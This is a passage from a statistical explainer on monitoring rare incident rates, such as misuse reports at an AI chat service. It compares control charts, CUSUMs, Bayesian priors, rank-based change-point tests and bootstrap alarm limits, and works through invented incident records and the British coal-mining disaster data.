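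Industrial statisticians face the same problem in factories with very few defects. Kim and Lee (2020), in *Geometric charts with bootstrap-based control limits using the Bayes estimator*, calculated how control charts perform when the analyst estimates the defect rate from a baseline sample and treats the estimate as exact. With 50,000 items and a true rate of one in 10,000, the sample contains five defects on average. The average run length of a gap chart with a target of 200 then varies between baseline samples, with a mean of about 161 and a standard deviation of 86. Even with 200 expected defects, the standard deviation is 33, and they consider at most 20 (a tenth of the target) adequate, based on earlier work.

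The problem also occurs outside rare-event monitoring. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) finds that estimation error substantially alters the run length of a CUSUM for normally distributed data, even with 1,000 baseline observations. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, a review by Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), concludes that charts generally need "impractically large" baseline samples to perform nearly as well as they would with known parameters.

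More sensitive charts are more affected by a poorly estimated baseline, which makes it harder to choose a method. *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found that estimation error affects the Bernoulli CUSUM more than the simple geometric chart. Albers' charts show the same pattern as $r$ grows. His approximation requires about 11 baseline failures for $r=1$, but as many as 284 for $r=5$, to keep the chance of a run length more than 20% below target to at most one in five. Waiting for five incidents therefore speeds up detection a great deal only if the analyst already has hundreds of incidents in the baseline.

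The *bootstrap* can partly correct this problem. It uses the estimated rate to simulate many baseline records that the analyst might have seen, which shows how much the estimate varies. The analyst then sets a cautious alarm limit, so that at least 90% of such charts should meet their target run length. Kim and Lee (2020) test this in *Performance of CCC-r charts with bootstrap adjusted control limits*, on charts that wait for one to five defects. The adjustment reduced the share of charts that fell short of the target from more than 40% in nearly every setting to about 10% or less.

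The adjustment slows detection, especially of modest changes. In the simulation with about ten expected baseline defects and a chart that waits for four defects, it raised the average wait after a doubling of the rate from 11,404 items to 21,125, or from about 11 defects to 21. After a fivefold rise, the wait grew only from 1,722 items to 1,985, or from about four defects to five. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the estimate also used prior information that was correct on average.

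When the required baseline sample is too large to collect, Lee and colleagues suggest monitoring a continuous variable instead. For a chat service, that might be a classifier's harmfulness score for each conversation. Such a score gives far more data, but a change in it need not mean a change in the rate of serious incidents.

### A small amount of clustering

A standard chart for counts raises an alarm when a count exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations. Under the Poisson model the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, so with a mean of 1/6 the limit is

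$$\tfrac16 + 3\sqrt{\tfrac16} \approx 1.39,$$

and any month with two incidents triggers an alarm. That happens about once in 80 months if the counts really are Poisson.

The usual model for overdispersed counts is the *negative binomial*, which describes Poisson counts whose rate varies from month to month. Its variance is $\mu + a\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $a$ is a dispersion parameter that equals zero in the Poisson case. With $\mu = 1/6$ and $a = 1.5$, the variance is only 25% larger than the mean, but a month with two or more incidents comes once in 43 months, so false alarms are nearly twice as common as under the Poisson model. The average run length of the CUSUM with threshold 2 also falls by about half, from 205 months to 103.

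Four incidents in 24 months are too few to detect an excess this small, because the chance that they all fall in different months is 77% under the Poisson model and 54% under this negative binomial.

Using the negative binomial from the start helps only if the analyst can estimate its extra parameter. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) proposes such alarm limits for medical quality control, where laboratories can estimate the parameter from historical control groups. With counts this small, even knowing the right variance is not enough. The three-sigma limit rises from 1.39 to 1.54, so two incidents still trigger an alarm. Raising the limit to three incidents would increase the average run length to 240 months under the negative binomial, but would miss most months during a fivefold rise.

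Varying risk causes similar trouble when the analyst leaves its observable causes out of the model. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* uses simulations to compare a standard CUSUM with one that adjusts for differences in baseline risk, both set for an average run length of 400. The standard chart's actual average ranged from about 267 to 443 across several cases, while the adjusted chart's stayed close to 400. But the simulations gave the adjusted chart the correct risk factors, which a developer facing a new kind of misuse may not know.

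Some departures from the model do less damage. Fang and colleagues cite studies in which designers made CUSUMs of exponential gaps extremely robust to a wrong distribution. This is a good argument for parametric methods, but the robustness concerns the shape of the gap distribution and would not help a developer whose baseline is wrong by a factor of three.

### Tuned for the wrong change

The analyst also has to choose $\lambda_1$, the rate to watch for, before anyone has seen the change. A Poisson CUSUM designed for a fivefold rise adds 1.61 to a running sum for each incident and subtracts 4 over the time in which the baseline would produce one incident. If the rate rises by a factor of $R$, the sum changes on average by $1.61R - 4$ over that time. This is negative when $R$ is below about 2.5, so after a doubling the sum still tends to fall, and it can reach the threshold only if enough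 incidents happen to occur close together.

The crude version has the same weakness. With a threshold of 2, it takes 5.7 months on average to detect a fivefold rise but about 34 months to detect a doubling. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a doubling produces fewer extra incidents. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise designing a CUSUM for the smallest change that is important to detect quickly, and note that the method was not meant to detect changes of every size efficiently.

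*CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) estimates the size of the increase in the failure rate from the data. The method was built to detect hospitals whose hip replacements failed too often, when nobody knew in advance how bad a problem hospital would be. The chart considers every patient with whom the increase could have started, divides the failures since then by the number expected at the baseline rate, and uses that ratio as the estimated increase. It sounds an alarm when the best-supported combination of start and size fits the data much better than no change. The estimate needs time to settle, so a CUSUM with the correct size chosen in advance can detect the increase sooner. The method also still requires a known baseline rate, which is much easier to get from a national register of hip replacements than from a developer's four incidents.

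### What outside information is worth

A developer who has recorded four incidents usually has other information too, which may include records from an earlier model, a similar product or a period of testing. Bayesian methods express this information as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the baseline before the new data arrive.

For Poisson counts, the convenient prior is a *gamma* distribution, which acts like an imaginary record of $a$ incidents in $b$ months. After $N$ real incidents in $T$ months, the estimated baseline is

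$$\hat\lambda = \frac{a+N}{b+T}.$$

Suppose we give experience with a similar service the same weight as observing two incidents in 12 months. Adding the four incidents observed in 24 months gives six in 36 months. The estimated rate is still 1/6 per month, but the 95% interval for a two-year count narrows from 1.1–10.2 to 1.5–7.8. Its upper limit is now about five times its lower limit, down from about nine times.

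The Bayesian analyst can then calculate the probability of future counts by averaging over all plausible baselines. If the baseline were known to be exactly 1/6 per month, the chance of five or more incidents in the next six months would be about 1 in 270. Averaging over the baselines that are plausible given the combined record of six incidents in 36 months raises the chance to 1 in 125. The second figure is better because it accounts for the possibility that the baseline was higher all along.

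A prior also helps when a record contains no events. In that case the ordinary estimate is zero, and the formula for a gap chart's limits cannot be used. This is why Kim and Lee, like Lee and colleagues, recommend a Bayesian estimate for very rare defects.

A prior from the wrong source can distort the estimate. If the similar service had six incidents in 12 months, the combined estimate would be 10 in 36, two-thirds higher than the developer's own record suggests, and a monitor built on it could miss a real rise. In Kim and Lee's study of geometric charts, with five expected baseline defects, a prior mean of twice the true rate increased the share of charts with too many false alarms from under 2% to about 13%. (Their charts also signal unusually long gaps between defects, and an overestimated baseline makes normal gaps look too long.) Without any adjustment the share was 51%, so a moderately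 wrong prior, used cautiously, did less harm than relying on five defects alone.

In a *hierarchical* model, the analyst assumes that the baselines of related products come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the records together, and uses it as the prior for each product. This pulls each product's estimate towards the group average, and the estimates for products with little exposure move the most. If the group's prior were worth two incidents in 12 months, a new product with no incidents in six months would get an estimate of 2/18 incidents per month, or one every nine months. Pooling makes sense if the products are interchangeable before anyone looks at their records. It makes less sense if nine are chatbots and the tenth is an agent with access to customers' email, because it would lower the estimate for the product most likely to be different.

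Zwetsloot and colleagues note that some Bayesian monitors are more complex than traditional charts and that their performance benefits are not yet well understood, even for a single series.

### A test built for a short history

Vaccine safety researchers face a problem similar to the developer's. They start monitoring when a new vaccine goes into use, adverse events are rare, and the historical record may contain only a few. The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) compares the number of events so far with the number expected from history, and treats that expected number as known. Li and Kulldorff (2010) introduced a conditional version that also treats the history as a limited sample.

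Suppose the history contains $c$ events over exposure $V$, and monitoring has so far found $k$ events over exposure $P$. Let $\bar\lambda = (c+k)/(V+P)$ be the rate in the two periods combined. When the new rate is higher than the old one, the test statistic is

$$c\,\log\frac{c/V}{\bar\lambda} + k\,\log\frac{k/P}{\bar\lambda},$$

and otherwise it is zero. This is the log-likelihood ratio between two separate rates and one common rate. By conditioning on the numbers of events, the test removes the unknown baseline from the false-alarm calculation. The analyst can then choose a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, say, up to a planned end of monitoring.

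The invented record has three incidents in its 18-month history and five in the following six months. The statistic is 2.5, which means the data are about 12 times as likely under two separate rates as under one. If the developer had known that the baseline was 1/6 per month, the same five incidents would have favoured an increase by 57 to 1. The conditional test keeps the analyst from treating a baseline estimated from three incidents as exact, though it can't make that estimate more precise.

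The test still assumes that events follow a Poisson process and that the old rate would have continued without a new hazard. It is also designed to detect an increase that was present from the first day of monitoring. This suits a new vaccine or the release of a new model, but it suits open-ended monitoring less well, because a long quiet period weakens later evidence of an increase. If the developer had started an ordinary MaxSPRT in month 1 with a known baseline of 1/6 per month, the test at month 24 would compare eight incidents with four expected, and the evidence for an increase would be under 5 to 1 instead of 57 to 1.

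The last six months of the invented record show roughly how much each assumption adds to sensitivity, provided the developer chose that period in advance. Under a Poisson model with a known baseline, the chance of five or more incidents in those months is 0.37%. If the baseline is unknown, the developer can use the Poisson model to calculate the chance that at least five of eight incidents would fall in the last quarter of the record, which is 2.7%. Shuffling the monthly counts, which doesn't require a Poisson model, gave 2.3%. In this example, nearly all the extra sensitivity comes from knowing the baseline, and the Poisson assumption alone adds none. Clustering of incidents within single months would invalidate the 2.7% figure but not the 2.3% from shuffling.

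## How can a rank test find a change in a finished record?

The p-value of 2.3% from shuffling the two-year record assumes that the developer picked out the last six months beforehand. In practice, people usually look through the finished record for the place where it seems to change. Rank tests use only the order of the counts from smallest to largest. They can search for the change without a model of the counts, and their p-values can account for the search.

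### Comparing two periods

The Mann-Whitney test asks whether the values in one period tend to be larger than those in another. Pair every earlier month with every later month. A pair scores $+1$ if the later month has more incidents, $-1$ if it has fewer, and 0 if the two are equal. With $k$ earlier months in a record of $n$, the total is

$$D_k = \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} \operatorname{sign}(x_j - x_i) = k(n+1) - 2\sum_{i\le k} r_i,$$

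where $r_i$ is the rank of month $i$, and months with equal counts share the average of their ranks.

A month with 200 incidents ranks no higher than a month with three if each is the highest in its record. This keeps one burst from dominating the result, but it also discards the size of the burst. If no values tie and the months are exchangeable, every order of the ranks is equally probable. The distribution of $D_k$ under "no change" therefore does not depend on the distribution that produced the counts.

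An invented year of monthly incident counts is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1. The first eight months contain one incident and the last four contain four, so the observed rate rose eightfold, from 1/8 to 1 per month. Splitting the record after month 8 gives 32 pairs of an earlier and a later month. The later month has the higher count in 22 pairs and the lower count in one, and the other nine are ties, so $D_8 = 22 - 1 = 21$.

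### Searching every split

Pettitt (1979), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to the Change-Point Problem*, turned this comparison into a search. His test calculates $D_k$ at every possible split and takes the largest absolute value, $K = \max_k |D_k|$, as the evidence for a change. The split that produces it is the estimated change point. For the one-year series:

| Split after month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
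|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D_k$ | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | **21** | 14 | 18 | 7 |

So $K = 21$, after month 8. The usual approximate p-value is

$$p \approx 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-6K^2}{n^3+n^2}\right),$$

which gives 0.49 here. Software documentation on Quantargo describes the approximation as good for p-values up to 0.5, so an analyst might accept this one and conclude that an eightfold rise is no more surprising than a coin landing heads.

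That would be a mistake, because the formula is badly wrong for this series. The alternative is to shuffle the 12 counts, repeat the whole search on each shuffled record, and count how often the maximum is at least as large as the real one. The counts have 1,980 distinct orders, and 276 of them give a $K$ of 21 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.14. Much of the discrepancy comes from ties, since eight of the 12 months are zero. Tied months add nothing to the score, so large values of $K$ are rarer than the formula implies. Correcting the formula for ties lowers its p-value to 0.26. The rest of the discrepancy comes from treating the 11 possible splits as a continuous range, which makes a high maximum more likely to occur by chance.

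The two-year record from earlier shows the same problem. Its statistic peaks at 57 after month 18, where the change was. The formula gives a p-value of 0.52, while counting all the orders gives 0.15, or 0.073 if the developer looks only for a rise. Searching for the change point therefore roughly triples the p-value from the 0.023 that the developer could report if it had chosen the last six months in advance.

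A long record has too many orders to list, so software shuffles it at random. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the p-value as $(1+m)/(B+1)$, where $m$ is the number of the $B$ random shuffles that produce a maximum at least as large as the real one. Under exchangeability, this controls the false-alarm rate for a record of any length, and ties can only lower that rate. The software has to repeat the full search on each shuffled record, because fixing the split at month 8 would test only for a change at that month, not for a change anywhere in the record.

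### What the zeros cost

Ranks of monthly counts summarize a sparse record poorly, even with an exact p-value. Nine of the 32 comparisons at the best split are ties. A zero in the middle of a long quiet period gets the same rank as a zero between two months with incidents, and a month with two incidents ranks only slightly above a month with one.

There are two ways to simplify the comparison. One is to ask only whether each month had an incident. Four months did, and three of them are among the last four months of the year. If the months are exchangeable, the probability of three or more falling there is $33/495$, or 0.067 (Fisher's exact test). The other is to treat each incident separately. Four of the five incidents fall in the last third of the year, and if each had an independent one-in-three chance of doing so, the probability of four or more would be $11/243$, or 0.045.

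These values look much better than 0.49, but both take the split after month 8 as given, and both count only a rise as evidence. Here are all three comparisons on equal terms, looking only for a rise:

| What the test compares | Split after month 8 chosen in advance | Best split found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of monthly counts | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Months with and without an incident | 0.067 | 0.079 |
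| Individual incidents | 0.045 | 0.064 |

None of the results is significant at the 5% level once the search is included. A developer who would also have reported a fall must double the figures in the last column. The methods differ little, and most of the apparent advantage over Pettitt's test came from the bad approximation and from leaving out the search.

Unlike the other two tests, the test on individual incidents also assumes that the two incidents in month 11 were independent. If the same jailbreak caused both, there were only four independent causes, three of them in the last third of the record, and the p-value with the split fixed rises from 0.045 to 0.11.

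Ellenberger, Lausen and Friede (2020), in *Exact change point detection with improved power in small-sample binomial sequences*, study the yes-or-no version of the search. They confirm that the standard large-sample approximations do poorly when the record is short or events are rare. Exact tests can lose power because many different records share the same score, so a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time may give them much less often. They break these ties by looking for further changes on either side of the best split. In 26 operations on children, 20 of which led to infections, this lowered the p-value from 0.071 to 0.057. The best split came before the 12th patient, although the hospital introduced its new infection procedure only after the 17th. They find that the improvement shrinks when events are very rare, as in a record that is mostly zeros.

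### Ranking the gaps

A developer who knows the exact dates can rank the gaps between incidents instead of the monthly counts. Exact gaps rarely tie, and a long quiet period becomes one large number instead of a row of identical zeros. The Mann-Whitney and Pettitt calculations are unchanged, but an increase in the rate now means shorter gaps.

In the two-year record, the eight incidents are separated by seven gaps of roughly 6, 5, 5, 2, 0, 2 and 1 months. The first three gaps are all longer than any of the last four. If the gaps are exchangeable, the three longest are equally likely to occupy any three of the seven positions, so the chance that they all come first is $1/35$, or 0.029. This holds for any distribution of gaps, exponential or not.

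No result could have been stronger with the split in that place, because the separation is already perfect. In general, with $a$ gaps before the split and $b$ after it, the permutation p-value cannot fall below

$$\frac{1}{\binom{a+b}{a}}.$$

With five gaps before and two after, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or 0.048. Even if the rate rose so sharply that the last two gaps lasted minutes instead of months, the test would only just reach the 5% level. If the developer would also have counted longer gaps as a change, the smallest possible p-value is $2/21$, and the test could not reach 5%.

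Searching for the split raises the smallest possible p-value further. When Pettitt's test searches seven untied gaps for a change in either direction, its p-value is never below 0.10. An eighth gap lowers this limit to $1/35$. The two-year record reaches the limit for seven gaps, so its p-value is 0.10, slightly lower than the 0.15 from monthly counts. In the one-year series, five incidents leave four gaps, and even a split chosen in advance can't give a p-value below $1/6$. Ranking gaps is therefore worse than ranking months in that series, because the gaps leave out the time before the first incident, which the monthly counts include.

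As with a gap chart, if use of the service is growing, the developer should measure the gaps between incidents by the number of conversations rather than the number of days. Adjusting for use works less well with monthly counts. If the risk is constant, dividing each count by the month's conversations gives every month the same expected rate, but the rate still varies more in quiet months than in busy ones, so the months are not exchangeable.

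Clusters are harder to deal with. If one faulty release causes 11 incidents in a week, the monthly record has one high count, but the record of gaps has ten very short gaps in a row, which looks like a change in the rate. A developer could merge incidents with a common cause before measuring the gaps, if someone can identify them. Song describes another approach, shuffling blocks of neighbouring observations so that most clusters stay intact. But its usual justification relies on long records, and a developer with seven gaps has hardly any blocks to shuffle.

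### The coal-mining disasters

Statisticians have tested these methods for decades on a record of British coal-mining explosions that each killed ten or more people. The record first appeared in 1952 as a list of gaps between disasters, and Jarrett published a corrected and extended version in 1979. According to R Documentation's *coal {boot}*, it contains 191 disasters between 15 March 1851 and 22 March 1962. The rate fell from about three disasters a year to about one. This proportional change is smaller than in the invented records, but the coal record contains far more events.

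Here are some published estimates of when the rate fell. A date such as 1891.5 means a change between 1891 and 1892.

| Method | Distribution assumed | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Mann-Whitney search | none | 1891.5 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov search | none | 1896.5 |
| E-divisive | none | 1887 |
| Student's t-test search | normal | 1886.5 |
| Bayesian change-point model | Poisson | 1890 (interval 1886 to 1896) |

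The first four estimates come from *Change Surfaces for Expressive Multidimensional Changepoints and Counterfactual Prediction* (2018), which ran each method on the yearly counts with its standard settings. The Poisson estimate comes from *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process* (2018). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov search compares the whole distribution of counts on either side of a split, rather than testing which side tends to be higher.

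The Mann-Whitney date is a year and a half from the Poisson estimate and well inside the Poisson interval. With 191 events, dropping the Poisson model changes the date little. The two distribution-free searches at the top of the table give dates five years apart, a larger gap than the one between the Mann-Whitney and Poisson dates. Even the t-test, which assumes a normal distribution, a strange choice for counts this small, gives a date within the interval.

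The Poisson interval for the date of the change spans ten years, even though the fall was large and many events came before and after it. A developer with only eight incidents should therefore expect to learn very little about when a change happened.

Distribution-free methods can also produce a set of possible dates. Song describes a procedure by Dandapanthula and Ramdas that tests, for each candidate date, whether the observations before it and the observations after it are each exchangeable. The dates that pass at the 5% level form a set that contains the true date at least 95% of the time. The procedure doesn't need a correction for testing many dates, because the set misses the true date only if the test rejects that date. In *Non-Parametric Confidence Sets for Change Points in Time Series of Extremes*, van Nooijen and Kolechkina built similar sets from Pettitt's test and from a CUSUM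 test, and found that they did at least as well as the classical versions on synthetic data. The candidates can include "no change", and for the one-year series a set built on Pettitt's statistic would include it, since its p-value is 0.14.

The causes of the fall in disasters are also uncertain. Parliament passed the Coal Mines Regulation Act in 1887, which limited child labour and set rules for inspection. The miners formed a national federation in 1889. Output per worker also dropped sharply at the end of the 1880s, and the documentation for *coal*, another copy of the data, reports a view that this reduced the opportunity for disasters. If so, the fall was at least partly a change in exposure rather than in safety. The yearly counts can't separate the two, and *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) notes that a more precise analysis would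 need to adjust for the size of the industry.

The change may also have been gradual. The model in *Change Surfaces* allows a gradual transition and estimates that the middle half of it took 5.6 years. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) considers a sharp drop more plausible, given what is known about the safety rules. A rank test can't settle this. Jassby and Cloern warn in *pett {wql}*, the manual for a version of Pettitt's test, that the test returns a supposed change point even when the trend is smooth. A small p-value is evidence that the years are not exchangeable, but the date that comes with it may be only the middle of a slow decline. The parametric approach has an advantage here, because someone willing to assume a Poisson process can compare the two explanations directly. Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process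 Change Point*, developed likelihood-ratio tests for choosing between a jump and a smooth trend, and illustrated them on the coal record.

### More than one change

According to *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021), most analyses of the coal record find a second change around 1945. Pettitt's test gives only one date, so it can't show both changes.

A second change can also hide the first. Suppose a service has four months with one incident each and eight months with none. If the four months with incidents come at the end of the year, Pettitt's test gives an exact p-value of 0.004. If they are months 5 to 8, it gives 0.51, because every split leaves at least one side with both kinds of month. This could easily happen with AI misuse if a jailbreak spreads for a few months before the developer fixes it.

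*E-divisive*, which Matteson and James (2013), in *A Nonparametric Approach for Multiple Change Point Analysis of Multivariate Data*, introduced, can search for any number of changes. It compares two stretches of the record by how far apart their values are:

$$\hat{\mathcal E} = 2 \times (\text{average difference between stretches}) - (\text{average difference within each, added together}).$$

Splitting the one-year series after month 8 gives $1.875 - (0.25 + 1) = 0.625$. The method multiplies this by a factor that depends on the lengths of the two stretches, and looks for the split with the highest result. The later stretch can end before the record does, so the method can compare a temporary wave with the months before it without including the quiet months afterwards. A permutation test then checks whether the split is significant. If it is, the method searches again within the resulting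 segments and stops when the best remaining split is not significant.

Matteson and James tested the method on normally distributed data with two changes. When the average shifted by one standard deviation, it recovered the segments about as accurately as a parametric method designed for such shifts. When the variance doubled, it did somewhat worse, with an accuracy score of 0.91 against 0.94 in the shortest records. But those records had 150 observations, and the method required at least 30 in each segment, which is two and a half years of monthly data. A service with one incident every six months would have five incidents in that time, and a wave shorter than 30 months could not form its own segment. An analyst can lower the minimum, but Matteson and James warn that subtle differences may need even longer segments. They also assume that the observations are independent.

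Apache Otava's *Change Point Detection* describes a tool that looks for changes in software performance using a version of E-divisive. The tool replaces the permutation test with a t-test, because shuffling was slow and could give different answers on the same data. This may be reasonable when measurements are plentiful, but with a handful of incidents the t-test would bring back the distributional assumption that the permutation test avoided. Speed is also hardly a concern for a record of 24 entries.

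The other main approach looks for all the changes at once. It gives each segment a score, known as a cost, that is low when the values in the segment are alike, and finds the set of change points with the lowest total. Adding a change point nearly always lowers the total score, so each one also adds a fixed penalty. Pruned Exact Linear Time (*PELT*) finds the best set quickly by discarding dates that can no longer be part of it. The usual parametric form of PELT bases the score on a distribution such as the normal or the Poisson.

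Haynes, Fearnhead and Eckley (2016), in *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection*, replaced that cost with one based on the observed values. For a threshold $t$, let $F$ be the share of a segment's $m$ values that are below $t$, counting values equal to $t$ as half. The segment's cost at that threshold is

$$-m\,[F\log F + (1-F)\log(1-F)],$$

which is zero if all the values lie on the same side. The method adds up this cost over about $4\log n$ thresholds taken from the data, with more of them near the extremes. In simulations with 1,000 observations and 11 changes in level, it found about 92% of the changes in a second and a half, while an earlier exact method found 93% in about 20 minutes. When only the shape of the distribution changed, it found 45%.

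Sparse counts give this method little information. The formula gives 13 thresholds for the 24-month record, but the record has only three distinct values, and eight of the thresholds are zero. At a threshold of zero, the half-weighting of ties blurs even the difference between months with incidents and months without. Haynes and colleagues chose the number of thresholds using records of 500 to 5,000 observations, and those tests give no evidence that their choice suits a record of 24 counts.

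The penalty matters even more, because it determines how many changes the method reports. Haynes and colleagues say that the default penalties do not always work well, so they recommend finding the best segmentation for every penalty in a range, plotting how well each one fits against its number of changes, and looking for the bend where further changes stop helping much. For a runner's heart rate over ten miles, this left 9, 10, 12 and 13 changes as reasonable answers. They acknowledge that choosing the bend can be subjective, and this approach gives no false-alarm probability. A developer could get one by shuffling the record many times and setting the penalty so that the method finds any change in only 5% of the shuffles. With eight incidents, a penalty that strict would probably allow at most one change.

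## How can a monitor run without knowing the normal rate?

Pettitt's test looks for a change in a complete record. An online monitor needs an alarm threshold before the data arrive, and setting one for the Poisson CUSUM requires a known baseline rate. A developer who doesn't know that rate can rank each new value against the earlier ones, resample a stable stretch of past data, or condition on the total number of events.

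### Ranking each new value as it arrives

A *sequential rank* is a new value's position by size among all the values so far. If nothing has changed and no values tie, the third gap between incidents is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest of the first three, whatever the order of the first two. In general, the $i$th rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $i$, independently of the earlier ranks. This holds for every continuous distribution, so one table of thresholds works for all of them.

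Liu, Yue and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate nonparametric chart for influenza epidemic monitoring*, turn each rank into a score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$th gap, counted from the shortest, a score that is positive for short gaps is

$$z_i = \frac{(i+1)/2 - r_i}{\sqrt{(i^2-1)/12}}, \qquad i \ge 2.$$

A CUSUM can add up these scores, subtracting a small constant such as 0.25 each time so that the sum tends to fall when nothing has changed. Here is the calculation for the two-year record, with invented exact dates that fit the monthly counts:

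| Gap in months | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank among gaps so far | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Score | 0 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.75 | 1.72 | 2.82 | 3.98 | 4.61 | 5.36 |

A threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once every 40 gaps between incidents, according to a standard approximation, or once every 20 years at the baseline rate. The alarm is raised at the second incident of month 21. This is three months earlier than with the crude CUSUM of monthly counts, which had a threshold of 2 and an average run length of 17 years.

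Luck had a lot to do with how early that alarm came. The second and third gaps were each slightly shorter than the one before, so the sum had already reached 1.72 at the first incident after the change, even though most of the third gap fell before the change. If the first three gaps had come in reverse order, the sum would have been zero at that point, and the alarm would have come in month 24.

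The evidence of a change also weakens if the monitor doesn't detect it early, because the new gaps join the sample that later gaps are compared with. Suppose the gaps are exponential and the rate rises fivefold after three of them. The first gap at the new rate is shorter than 83% of the earlier gaps on average. Once nine more gaps have joined the record, the next is shorter than only 58% of them, and the monitor is close to treating the new rate as normal. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, say that charts based on ordinary ranks are made for situations where the analyst declares the current state of the process normal, whatever it is. A service that was unsafe from its first day would therefore not look unusual on such a chart.

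Researchers disagree about how far the false-alarm guarantee protects an individual user. Critics of self-starting charts, which learn the baseline as they run, pointed out that two people using the same method can have very different false-alarm rates because their first few readings differ. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, reply that the average is what matters if the user collects fresh readings after every alarm. They call the concern "vacuous" for rank CUSUMs, which estimate no parameters.

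This claim seems too strong for a developer with few incidents. If gaps are exponential with an average of six months, there is a 5% chance that the first three all last longer than six months. In that case, the fourth gap has at least a 63% chance of being the shortest so far, instead of the 25% on which the chart is based. The stated run length is correct on average over all possible baselines, but a developer who expects one false alarm in 20 years will never restart the chart enough times to see that average.

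### What ties and signs do to the thresholds

Monthly counts contain many ties, and the result depends on how the analyst ranks them. Liu and colleagues use a formula meant for continuous data, which counts how many values so far are less than or equal to the new one. If it is applied to counts, a month with no incidents gets the top rank when it follows a run of months with none. A CUSUM set up to detect increases would then give a service with no incidents the scores 1.00, 1.22, 1.34 and 1.41 in months 2 to 5. With a threshold of 3, it would raise an alarm in month 5.

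Giving tied months the average of their ranks prevents this, but the scores then vary less than the formula assumes. For Poisson counts with a mean of 1/6, their variance is about 39% of the assumed value. That percentage depends on the share of months without incidents, so the right threshold again depends on the rate the developer doesn't know.

Another remedy is *jittering*, which adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every count. *Using Transcripts for Nonparametric Monitoring of Serial Dependence* (2026) notes that this lets charts designed for continuous data handle counts. Jittering makes the thresholds valid again, but in the same Poisson example, 61% of the variance of the scores would be noise added by the analyst, and two analysts with the same record could get alarms in different months. *Nonparametric Monitoring of Spatial Dependence* (2024) also uses jittering and acknowledges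 that ties can carry information, which the noise destroys. *Signed Rank Chart For Tied Observations* (2025) keeps the ties and uses deep learning to approximate the distribution of the rank statistic, so the chart's limits are no longer exact.

Rank charts can work on fairly low counts if the record is long. Liu and colleagues simulated Poisson series averaging less than one event per period and set the average run length to 500. When one of the averages rose by 0.25, their chart took 105 periods to detect the change if it followed 100 stable periods, and 53 if it followed 400. For a developer who counts by month, 100 periods is more than eight years.

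A *sign* chart is simpler still, recording only whether each value is above or below the normal median. If the median is right, each value is equally likely to fall on either side, whatever the distribution. Muritala, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring*, build such a chart for several data streams at once. With the average run length set to 370, it takes three to six samples to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of values at or above the median. But the median number of incidents per month is zero, and every monthly count is at or above zero, so the chart could not detect a rise in incidents.

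The developer could instead record whether each gap is longer or shorter than the median gap, but this requires knowing the median, which is another form of the baseline. Estimating it from the first three gaps in the invented record gives 5.2 months. If the gaps are exponential with a true average of six months, 58% of them are shorter than that, so the test would be biased toward short gaps even if the rate had not changed.

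*Signed-rank* charts also use each value's distance from the median. Abid, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *An enhanced nonparametric quality control chart with application related to industrial process* that these charts assume symmetry, and that asymmetry can undermine their results. Lombard and van Zyl's signed version also requires symmetry. Gaps between random events are far from symmetric, since most are short and a few are very long.

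### Resampling the baseline

The bootstrap, which earlier showed how much an estimated baseline could vary, can also replace the probability model itself. Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits*, start from data collected while the process was stable. Their method has four main steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of the baseline data, smoothing out the gaps between observed values.
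2. Draw new values at random from that distribution and run a CUSUM on them, as a simulation of a future in which nothing changes.
3. Repeat this many times, recording how high the sum tends to be after it has been above zero for one step, two steps and so on.
4. Set a separate alarm limit for each of these durations, then adjust all the limits together until the simulated average run length matches the target.

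The separate limits help because a sum of 3 is more surprising one step after the last reset than 30 steps after it. Beyond a chosen number of steps, often 30 to 50, the method uses a single limit.

Chatterjee and Qiu first tested their limits on distributions they treated as known. An ordinary CUSUM designed for normally distributed data, with a target average run length of 200, actually averaged 670 on right-skewed data and 120 on left-skewed data. With their limits, the averages were 207 and 195. When they instead estimated the distribution from 1,000 baseline values, the averages stayed between about 184 and 217. They report that results were quite satisfactory with about 100 baseline values and improved with more.

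These results are for continuous measurements. For sparse counts, the number of incidents in the baseline matters more than the number of months. The first 18 months of the invented record have 15 zeros and three ones. If the developer resamples those months, each simulated month has a 1/6 chance of one incident and never has two. In these simulations, the CUSUM with the crude score and a threshold of 1.5 has an average run length of 228 months. If the real counts are Poisson with the same mean, it is actually 66 months. False alarms would then come more than three times as often as planned, even though the developer estimated the rate exactly, because the baseline happened to have no month with two incidents.

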